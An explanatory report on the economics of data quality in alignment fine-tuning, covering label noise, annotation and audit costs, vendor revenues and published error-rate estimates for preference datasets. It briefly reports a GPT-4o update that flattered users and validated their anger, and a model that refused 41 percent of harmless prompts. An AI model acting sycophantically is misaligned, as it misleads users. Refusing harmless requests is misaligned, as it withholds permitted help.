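# Small expert-checked datasets or full dataset audits: the economics of data quality in alignment fine-tuning

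## What is the choice between a small curated set and a full audit?

Alignment fine-tuning is the stage of training that teaches a language model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The model can already continue almost any text, and developers train it further on example answers and comparisons between answers. People write and label some of this data, and other models produce the rest. Much of the data is wrong, inconsistent or redundant.

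A team that wants better data works within an annotation budget, the money and expert time it can put into producing and checking labels. It can pay experts to build a small dataset and check every item, audit the whole dataset it already owns and repair or discard the bad items, or combine the two. The right choice depends largely on which resources the team is short of, because the approaches save different ones.

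### How a model learns from the data

Instruction data consists of prompts paired with example answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A model that has only learned to continue text may reply with more questions about capitals. An instruction example pairs the prompt with the answer a user would want, such as "The capital is Paris." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate such answers.

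A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer is better. Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run before resting. If a labeller prefers the warmer reply, it is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert points out that "chosen" does not mean correct, since both answers may be wrong. Preference data is popular partly because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

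A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs to score answers. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, where r is the score of an answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance that a judge prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model.

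*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to drop the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. An answer's score now measures how much more probable the model makes that answer than it did before this stage began, and the same Bradley-Terry formula applies. Current training recipes often add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the rewards come from checking the answer and need no preference labels.

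The DPO objective also shows why wrong labels can do more damage than their share of the dataset suggests. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently ranks it. If the model already ranks a pair correctly with an implicit reward margin of 3, a correct label gives the pair a weight of about 0.05, since there is little left to learn, while a reversed label gives it a weight of about 0.95, roughly twenty times as much. Many teams also use each pair twice. In *Human or Synthetic?*, for example, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the full pairs. There, a reversed label first teaches the model to imitate the worse answer and then pushes it away from the better one.

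### What counts as a wrong label

The label noise rate is the share of labels that differ from what careful, qualified judges would give. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper, reproduces a pair of answers from a public safety dataset to a user who asks how to hide a license plate to steal gas. The answer labeled safe gives advice on where to put the plate, while the one labeled unsafe gives none. Most judges would say the labels are reversed.

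Other cases are less clear. The annotators of that dataset were asked to mark the *safer* answer, so a label can follow the instructions and still mark a harmful answer as the one to copy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined human preference scores in two datasets and found that the typical annotator treats similar prompts inconsistently, so the problem is not limited to a few careless people. Some pairs may have no settled right answer to check a label against, and any noise rate depends on the standard the judges apply.

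The pattern of the mistakes matters as well as their number. If 20 of 100 similar labels are wrong at random, the 80 correct ones outweigh them, and the model still learns the right behaviour, but more slowly. Systematic errors, such as labellers consistently preferring the longer answer, all push the model in the same direction, so more data from the same labellers only reinforces the mistake.

### Ways to spend the budget on 100,000 pairs

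Suppose a team has 100,000 preference pairs and doesn't yet know that 20 percent of the labels are wrong. Real error rates vary a lot between datasets, and this example uses 20 percent to keep the arithmetic simple.

The team could set the pile aside and build an expert-verified set, a small dataset in which a qualified person has checked every item under a written protocol. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), curators paired answers that experts had written or approved with model answers that they had rejected, so the same work also produced preference pairs. The protocol is written down because, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes, many annotation protocols leave the criteria vague, particularly when the annotators are experts, and experts also take shortcuts when judging citations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used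 a stricter protocol that required annotators to use a search engine for factual questions and to have code executed before judging it. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgement themselves.

Automatic selection uses machine scores to choose a subset of an existing dataset, with no new human labels. The scores may reflect quality, difficulty, variety or similarity to a target task. Unless they also correlate with whether the labels are correct, the subset will contain about the same share of errors as the full dataset.

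A full audit, by people or machines, examines every item and removes, relabels or keeps it. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) divides the job into finding the suspect pairs and deciding what to do with them, which for a preference pair usually means deleting it or swapping its label. Machine audits often use an LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a person. In one such audit, close in size to the example here, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a small OpenAI model to check 92,840 safety pairs and kept 11.8 percent of them. It kept only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. This is a much stricter test than the original annotators faced, so the other 88 percent were not necessarily mislabelled.

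In a sample audit, the team checks only a random sample to estimate how many errors the whole dataset contains. If experts check 400 pairs and find 80 wrong, the noise rate is probably between 16 and 24 percent. Checking 1,600 would narrow the margin of error from four points to two. The size of the dataset hardly affects this precision, so a sample audit is cheap for a large dataset. However, it leaves nearly all the bad pairs in the dataset.

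The table works through these options for the 100,000 pairs. It assumes that careful human checkers make no mistakes, which makes the options that rely on them look better than they are. The sizes of the verified set and the selected subset are arbitrary.

| Route | New human judgements | Pairs in training | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 0 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
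| Expert-verified set | 2,000 | 2,000 | close to 0 |
| Automatic selection | 0 | 10,000 | about 2,000 |
| Full audit by people, with relabelling | 100,000 | 100,000 | close to 0 |
| Sample audit | 400 | 100,000 | about 20,000 |

A team can also combine the two approaches by buying a few thousand labels verified by people and using them to guide a model that labels the rest. Liu and colleagues call the human-verified labels "gold" and the model-produced labels "silver".

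### What each approach saves

An expert-verified set reduces the number of labels a team needs, which saves money only if the team has not bought them yet. A team starting from nothing that can manage with 2,000 pairs avoids buying the other 98,000. The team in the example has already paid for them, so the verified set is an extra expense that only a better model can justify.

With automatic selection, the labels are already paid for, so the main saving is in compute. *H-MSAE* (2026) gives the usual rationale that large instruction collections are repetitive, so a compact subset can preserve the useful part and take less compute to train on. But scoring the data also takes compute. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) define the total as the compute used to score every item in the pool plus the compute used to train on the items kept.

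Selecting a small subset can take more compute than training on the full dataset, depending on how the items are scored. For a rough calculation, compute can be measured in forward passes. Running an item through the model once takes one pass, and training on it takes about three. Training once on 100,000 items therefore takes 300,000 passes. Scoring them all by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, takes 100,000 passes with a model of the same size, and training on the best 10,000 takes another 30,000. The total of 130,000 is well under 300,000, although the passes used for scoring could have trained the model on about 33,000 more items. Methods that score each item by its effect on the model's training need about three passes per item, which brings the total to 330,000, more than training on everything.

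Yin and Rush trained over 600 models on instruction data to compare data selection methods. Perplexity scoring made the best use of compute only when the model being trained was about five times the size of the model doing the scoring. For methods that need more compute, the ratio was about ten. Word matching, which needs little compute, usually did better for the same compute budget. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) concludes that compute-heavy selection is worthwhile only when a team can spread the compute it uses over enough later training. Such selection is therefore easier to justify for a laboratory that will train many models from one pool than for a team that will train once.

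An audit can recover value from labels a team has already paid for. In the example, a fifth of the labelling bill went on labels that mislead the model, and a successful audit corrects or at least removes them. A full audit by people saves nothing on annotation, though, because someone must reread all 100,000 prompts and 200,000 answers. Machine checking is far cheaper, but it adds the machine's own mistakes to the dataset. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human-labelled pair at roughly 130 times that of a pair that models both write and label. Audits can also reduce the risk of releasing a model with an unnoticed fault, a benefit that does not appear in a labelling or computing bill.

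### What "better" can mean

Claims that one approach beats another rest on different measurements, and these do not always move together.

Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs on which the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score. It is easy to measure, but it only weakly predicts how good the final model will be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists being able to test the reward model on its own as an advantage of having a separate one. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that gains at the top of the standard benchmark, RewardBench, often brought no gain on seven others. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model separately with two reward models that had similar benchmark accuracy. The language model kept improving in one run but collapsed in the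 other, even though the reward in that second run kept rising. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concluded that good accuracy is necessary for this kind of training but not sufficient.

Win rate measures the quality of the final model's answers. Banerjee and colleagues gave each trained model 2,048 test prompts and had an LLM judge compare its answers with reference answers. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the model's answer. Two people checked 50 of these comparisons for each task. On general helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time and with the judge 72 and 76 percent of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60 percent of the time. A gap of a point or two between datasets is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Studies of cleaning often instead report a win-tie rate against the model trained on the uncleaned data. Because ties count as successes,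 a model with a win-tie rate of 50 percent loses more often than it wins if there are any ties. Yeh and Li also report the average score from an independent reward model, and in one of their tests, cleaning produced a win-tie rate of 57 percent but lowered that average.

A safety evaluation should measure at least how often a model refuses harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would be safe but useless. Lyu (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, trained a model with DPO on 465 pairs, using labels that an auditor can recompute from stored judgements and written rules. The model refused 85 percent of toxic prompts, but also 41 percent of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

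Surprises after release are the hardest to quantify. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o did well in offline evaluations and a small user trial, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, found that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. One suspected cause was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. That bias is a systematic error of the kind described above, and the evaluations had no specific test for it.

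OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a habit that took months to trace. The company found that a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers with such creatures, and that the habit had spread to answers outside that personality. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5, a later model, turned up many more examples. A careful reader would probably have passed any one of them, since a single mention of a goblin is harmless. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

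## What does alignment data cost?

A team with 100,000 preference pairs needs to know what one judgement costs before deciding whether to read all of them or only a few. Prices vary about a thousandfold, from roughly a cent for a model to check a pair to more than ten dollars for a professional to spend five minutes on it.

### The price of one judgement

Liu and colleagues published unusually detailed figures for the human labelling behind Skywork-Reward-V2. Fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. If the slowest pairs were also the most expensive, they cost about $8.40 per hour of work. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or about 100,000 labels, which would cost $10,000 to $70,000 at those prices. Some of the authors also labelled pairs without pay, so the labour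 was worth more than the amount paid.

These annotators were trained but were not specialists. Liu and colleagues found that only a domain expert could judge some pairs. For those, they considered language models with search tools the only practical alternative to expensive expert annotation.

Specialists are usually paid by the hour. Many of the public rates come from Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals as contractors to produce training data for AI laboratories. In January, Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings that ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and Mercor claimed an average of $86 on its website. At the $10 rate, the closest of these to ordinary crowd work, a label costs about 17 cents if the worker spends a minute on each pair.

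Rates for professionals were similar later in the year. A July listing described in InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to audit how a model builds a portfolio, profiles risk and plans retirement withdrawals. In November, Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) put the going rate for specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more. The $1,000 an hour in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) is an outlier, more than ten times Mercor's claimed average. All of these rates are advertised or claimed, and recruiters have reason to advertise their best ones.

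The laboratory also pays more than the worker receives. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, based on fundraising documents obtained by the technology news site The Information. At that ratio, an hour of work costs the laboratory about $129 if the contractor earns $86, and $225 if the contractor earns $150.

Model labels are far cheaper than human labels. For budgeting, Liu and colleagues assume round figures of $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for a label from a model that has human-verified examples to follow. They assume $0.01 for bulk checking, done mostly by a reward model, with an LLM judge handling some of the rest.

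Cheaper labels are not always less accurate. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs by several methods and counted how often the new labels matched the originals. Models without human guidance did worst, matching on 75 percent of objective pairs and 63 percent of subjective ones. People working without AI tools matched on 81 and 76 percent. Models given similar human-verified examples matched on 93 and 84 percent. The labels from this last method are the ones priced at $0.05, which excludes the cost of having people verify the examples first.

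The table shows the cost of 100,000 pairs at these prices, assuming that professionals spend five minutes on each pair and the vendor keeps a third of what the laboratory pays.

| Who checks the pair | Source of the price | Cost per pair | Cost of 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, with some help from an LLM judge | Liu and colleagues, planning figure | $0.01 | $1,000 |
| LLM judge with human-verified examples | Liu and colleagues, planning figure | $0.05 | $5,000 |
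| Trained annotator | Liu and colleagues, reported range | $0.10–$0.70 | $10,000–$70,000 |
| Professional at $86 an hour | Fortune, Mercor's claimed average | $10.75 | about $1.1 million |
| Finance expert at $150 an hour | Fortune, top listed rate | $18.75 | about $1.9 million |

Instruction data costs more per item because someone has to write the answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on Mercor's contractors, describes a project on which several hundred people wrote sample prompts and ideal answers. For each prompt they also wrote a rubric, a detailed list of criteria for an ideal answer. Each task took several hours. The recruitment post that led one contractor, Katya, to Mercor promised at least $45 an hour for copywriting. At that rate, a three-hour task costs $135 in pay, or about $200 including the vendor's share, so 1,000 examples would cost around $200,000.

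### What the price per label leaves out

Someone has to write the instructions first. Liu and colleagues wrote general principles, then guidelines for each type of task and for how objective or controversial a question was. Models drafted further criteria for every pair, and people checked 500 of these drafts. The estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 does not itemise any of this preparation.

The preparation made the labels much more useful. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, then used each set to improve a reward model that scored 71.0 on average across benchmarks. Labels added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. The gain was 1.1 points with the drafted criteria and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants. A team that compares quotes by price per label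 could easily buy labels made without any of this preparation and expect the gains of the full protocol.

Recruiting and vetting cost money too. Mercor interviews applicants with an AI system, and Fortune reports that staff then review the interviews. Katya also had to pass a background check and install monitoring software before starting. Other workers reviewed the contractors' finished tasks. A laboratory that buys from a vendor pays for this work through the vendor's margin, and one that hires its own annotators has to do it itself.

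Second opinions can cost more than the first label. Suppose two trained annotators label every pair at $0.50 each, and a professional settles their disagreements at $10.75 a pair. With the 80 percent agreement that Banerjee and colleagues found for general helpfulness, the average pair costs $3.15, of which $2.15 goes to the professional. With the 60 percent they found for summaries, it costs $5.30. These averages are about six and eleven times the quoted price of $0.50, and vague guidelines raise them further by producing more disagreements.

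Some of the labour produces no usable data. Liu and colleagues discarded a pair when the annotator could not tell which answer was better, for example when both answers asked the user for clarification in slightly different words. If a team discards one pair in five, each pair it keeps costs 25 percent more.

Labeling also takes time. At 2,500 labels a week, 100,000 labels take 40 weeks, and the models that a team wants to train or use as judges will have changed by then. Liu and colleagues replaced their weaker judges with newer models before their project ended. They also could not test each component across the full process, partly because the rounds of annotation took so long. A vendor can put hundreds of people on a project at once, but the work can still be interrupted. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.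 A laboratory that revives such a project may have to recruit and train people again.

### How much laboratories pay vendors

Most large vendors are private, so public totals come from leaks, company statements and outside estimates. The best recent figures are for Mercor, which took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 percent of that revenue came from makers of AI foundation models, and Mercor has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers.

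The comparison with the whole of 2025 implies revenue of about $360 million for that year. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarised the same report but described the 70 percent as year-on-year growth, which would make Mercor's expansion look much slower than it was. According to the summary, Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46 percent next year and 56 percent in 2030. If contractors' pay makes up nearly all of the direct cost, laboratories now pay about $1.50 for every dollar that reaches a worker, and would pay about $2.27 at a margin of 56 percent.

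If two-thirds of the $614 million went to contractors, they received about $410 million, or $2.3 million a day. That fits with other reports. Fortune reported about $2 million a day in January, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, reported more than $4 million a day in August, shared among 30,000 contractors. The August figure averages about $133 per contractor per day, or an hour and a half of work at $86 an hour. Many contractors evidently work part-time or only on some days, so the hourly rate is a poor guide to what they earn in a year.

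Larger numbers for Mercor are usually annualised, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reported in July that the company said it had reached $2 billion on this basis. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates $3 billion for the end of October. If monthly revenue stayed at the level implied by the $2 billion, Mercor would take in about $1.6 billion in 2026. Sacra's estimate implies a total nearer $2 billion.

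Scale AI, an older vendor, took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg. If Scale met that forecast, it and Mercor together took in about $2.4 billion that year. That total excludes Surge AI, Turing and other competitors, and the annotators whom laboratories employ directly.

Not all of this spending is on alignment data, either. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, describes Mercor as selling evaluations, simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise, and services to ordinary businesses. AI laboratories also pay it to test models, and much of the training data is meant to make models better at professional work. The public figures do not show how much is spent on instruction data or preference pairs.

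### Is human data more expensive than compute?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the marginal compute for top models released in 2024. They compared the total estimated revenues of major labelling vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported cost of training models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The marginal compute cost covers only each model's final training run and excludes buildings, hardware purchases and earlier research.

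The two totals do not cover the same activity. Vendor revenue includes evaluation and other services, and some of it comes from companies whose models may not be in the compute total. Google, for instance, is a longstanding customer of Scale AI, but Zhu and Kang name no Google model. These differences would overstate labelling costs relative to compute, but the labelling total also leaves out work that laboratories do in-house, which would understate them.

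Zhu and Kang's growth figures look less reliable. They report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, and they attribute much of the rise in labelling costs to Mercor. But if the 2024 total includes Scale AI's $870 million, 88-fold growth would put the whole group's 2023 revenue in the low tens of millions of dollars, which is hard to believe. Mercor was also too small to account for much of such a rise if the total were accurate, since Sacra puts its annualised revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024.

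The most important exclusion is research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The share for final runs was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they went public.

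These shares reverse the result. If final runs are 9.6 percent of research compute across the industry, labelling falls from 3.1 times the compute bill to about 0.3 times, or about 0.7 times with MiniMax's share. This calculation applies three uncertain estimates to a whole industry, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model. But a simpler comparison supports the same conclusion, since OpenAI's research compute alone cost almost six times Scale AI's revenue that year.

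Zhu and Kang also estimate data costs for two models, assuming a price of about $100 per item. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, took $360 of compute to train, and its 600 annotations would cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used $500,000 of compute and about 140,000 examples, which would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 per item, the data would cost about 17 times as much as compute for SkyRL-SQL and 3 times as much for MiniMax-M1.

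A price of $100 an item is plausible for writing and checking a difficult problem with its solution, since it buys about 47 minutes of a professional's time at $129 an hour, but it is far too much for an ordinary preference label. Data and compute would cost the same at $0.60 an item for SkyRL-SQL, within the range that Liu and colleagues report for a preference pair, and at about $3.57 an item for MiniMax-M1. The $14 million is also hypothetical, since Zhu and Kang give it as the cost if people had labelled the examples instead of another model producing them. It is 28 times the cost of the training run, but only about a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute over a year.

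*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives a much larger ratio. It estimates that paying people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. That data consists of the trillions of words from books and websites that models learn from before alignment begins. The estimate is part of an argument about what developers owe to writers, and no team choosing between a curated set and an audit would have to pay that amount.

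For that team, the marginal comparison is often the useful one, because it is deciding whether to buy more labels for a model it already has. Denain and Wu convert arithmetic operations, or FLOP, into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Labeling 100,000 pairs of answers at $0.50 a pair would cost $50,000, while one pass of DPO on them would cost between $15 and $75 for a model with 8 billion parameters. This estimate assumes that each answer with its prompt is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). DPO needs about eight operations per parameter per token, six to train the model and two to run the frozen copy it is compared with, so the training run takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. The training cost is based on Denain and Wu's assumptions that a chip can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, runs at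 15 to 35 percent of that speed and costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

Even a hundred experimental runs would cost a fraction as much in compute as the labelling does, and the team can reuse the labels in every run. Larger models and reinforcement learning take far more compute, so the ratio of compute costs to labelling costs is different at a frontier laboratory. But for a small team that trains a small model, saving compute is a poor reason to choose a small dataset.

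### Which pairs should an expert read?

When an expert's time costs hundreds of times as much as a model's, a team can afford to have a model read everything to decide what the expert should read. Suppose the team has $50,000 to find errors in its 100,000 pairs, of which 20,000 are wrong. At $10.75 a pair, experts can read about 4,650 pairs. If the team picks those pairs at random, the experts will find about 930 errors, at $54 each.

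Now suppose the team first spends $5,000 on an LLM judge that flags suspicious pairs, and half of the flagged pairs turn out to be wrong. The remaining $45,000 pays for about 4,190 expert readings, which find about 2,090 errors at $24 each, including the cost of the judge. The result depends on the judge's precision. If only 20 percent of the flagged pairs were wrong, the same share as in the whole dataset, the team would have wasted the $5,000. The judge will also miss any mistake it would make itself, so experts still need to read some pairs chosen at random.

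At $0.50 a pair, the same $50,000 would pay for trained annotators to read all 100,000 pairs once.

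## How many labels in existing datasets are wrong?

The calculations so far assume that 20 percent of the labels are wrong. Published estimates for real datasets range from about 1 to 48 percent. Estimates for HH-RLHF, which many researchers have examined, range from about 15 to 39 percent, even though they all concern the same labels.

### HH-RLHF and the 63 percent figure

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public collection of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) counted more than 1,000 citations of it and over 200 models trained on it.

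*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its helpfulness and harmlessness data. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it selected them by spot-checking their writing, not their labels. It did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies that contained dead links. Bai and colleagues deliberately favored quantity, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more intensive checking.

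Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of roughly 320 test examples. Later papers sometimes repeat this number as the agreement between annotators. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) do so in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* and treat it as a ceiling for their own labelling method.

Models can agree with the crowdworkers more often than Anthropic's researchers did. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on HH-RLHF with DPO picked the crowdworkers' preferred answer on 68 to 69 percent of the test pairs. A model can learn habits that the crowdworkers share with each other but not with Anthropic's researchers. The 320 examples may also be unusually hard, since Anthropic's own preference model scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

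### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose two annotators judge pairs that each have one right answer, and each errs independently at rate e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives:

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With agreement of 63 percent, the square root is about 0.51 and e is about 24.5 percent. This estimate is imprecise from sampling error alone, because with 320 examples the true agreement could easily be 58 or 68 percent, which would make e 30 or 20 percent, respectively.

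The formula also assumes that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers make errors at the same rate. If the researchers made no mistakes, the crowdworkers account for all of the disagreement and their error rate is 37 percent. If the researchers erred on 10 percent of pairs, the crowdworkers' rate is about 34 percent.

A more serious problem is the assumption that every disagreement is an error. When two answers are equally good, two people will agree half the time, though neither is wrong. If 40 percent of the pairs were such toss-ups, 63 percent agreement would imply an error rate of 17 percent on the rest, or about 10 percent of all labels. If 74 percent were toss-ups, it would imply no errors. So many toss-ups are hard to believe, because Anthropic had already dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference.

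Agreement was higher for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, and a second group 77.3 percent. Under the formula, these figures imply error rates of 16 and 13 percent. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, which also implies an error rate of 16 percent. Researchers who know a task well are unlikely to misjudge one summary in six through carelessness, so many of those disagreements were probably close calls.

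### Why other estimates for HH-RLHF differ

Some researchers have used reward models to look for wrong labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their scores. The rejected answer scored higher in about 25 percent of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on labels favouring the other answer. *RLTHF* (2025) took the same approach with a single reward model and also found 25 percent for HH-RLHF, and 20 percent for TL;DR, a dataset of summaries.

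The close match with 24.5 percent is partly luck, because reward models make mistakes too. If the labels are wrong at rate e and the model at rate m, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, the model will disagree with the labels at this rate:

disagreement = e + m − 2em

If 14 percent of the labels were wrong, a model that errs on 15 percent of pairs would disagree with 25 percent of the labels. The method can also underestimate errors, because a reward model learns the labellers' systematic errors and scores those labels as correct.

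Song and colleagues got lower figures with an LLM judge. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each record alongside a similar one whose label seemed to conflict with it, and asked whether either label was reversed. In random samples, the judge faulted 14.9 percent of training records and 18.4 percent of test records. This is a narrower test than relabelling every pair, because the judge could fault a record only if it found a contradiction between the two.

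The choice of judge also changes the result. Song and colleagues had two more models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, judge the suspicious test pairs. Any two of the three judges agreed on only 60 to 68 percent of them, mostly because some were stricter than others about calling a label wrong. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, at least two judges confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. A weaker judge can be useless for finding wrong labels. Galatolo and Beloucif found that Qwen 3 14B, a mid-sized open model, matched 90 percent of the labels in a dataset called Nectar but only 47 percent in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, so a team that trusted it would conclude that more than half of the HH-RLHF labels were wrong.

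The highest estimate comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues, in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (May 2026). They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags items whose labels conflict with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples, or 38.97 percent. The 321,600 total is twice the number of training pairs, so each sample must be a single answer, presumably labelled good if the annotator chose it and bad if not.

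An answer that lost a comparison may still be good. *SEAL* (2024) classified 78 percent of the chosen answers in HH-RLHF as helpful, and 70 percent of the rejected ones. If "chosen" is taken to mean helpful and "rejected" to mean unhelpful, then 22 percent of the chosen answers and 70 percent of the rejected answers have the wrong label. That averages 46 percent, even if the annotators got every comparison right.

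The other results from Pan and colleagues fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 47.77 percent of SHP, another dataset of comparisons, but only 1.44 to 6.09 percent of each of three datasets that rate answers separately. The 38.97 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many HH-RLHF pairs have reversed labels. The estimates that count pairs suggest 15 to 25 percent, and the running example's 20 percent is the midpoint of that range.

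### UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and instruction data

UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with answers that GPT-4 scored, so any errors in its labels are the model's. HelpSteer and its successor HelpSteer2, both from Nvidia, contain human ratings. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to check preference pairs from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and two other collections. In each collection, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs.

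That leaves 20 to 30 percent in dispute, while Cleanlab flagged 6.09 percent of UltraFeedback and 3.58 percent of HelpSteer. The reward model had the harder task, because it had to rank two answers that were often very similar. Pan and colleagues split the answers in these datasets into those with above-median scores and the rest, so Cleanlab only had to look for answers in the wrong group. Djuhera and colleagues found that many HelpSteer pairs had nearly equal scores. Small mistakes by the raters or the reward model can reverse the order of such pairs.

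Song and colleagues searched HelpSteer2 for answers with a perfect helpfulness rating that resembled answers with a very low one. In a random sample of 70 such pairs that their method had not flagged as suspicious, an LLM judge found four (5.7 percent) in which both answers had the same flaw. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 14 percent. This rate also covers only one kind of inconsistency, so it is not an error rate for the whole dataset.

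| Dataset | Estimate | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 24.5% | Inferred from 63% agreement, if all disagreement is error | Bai and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | About 25% | Ten reward models score the rejected answer higher on average | Wang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | 14.9% (training), 18.4% (test) | LLM judge compares random records with conflicting neighbours | Song and colleagues |
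| HH-RLHF | 38.97% | Cleanlab flags individual answers | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 20–30% | Independent reward model does not favour the chosen answer | Djuhera and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 6.09% | Cleanlab flags individual answers | Pan and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | 20–30% | Independent reward model does not favour the chosen answer | Djuhera and colleagues |
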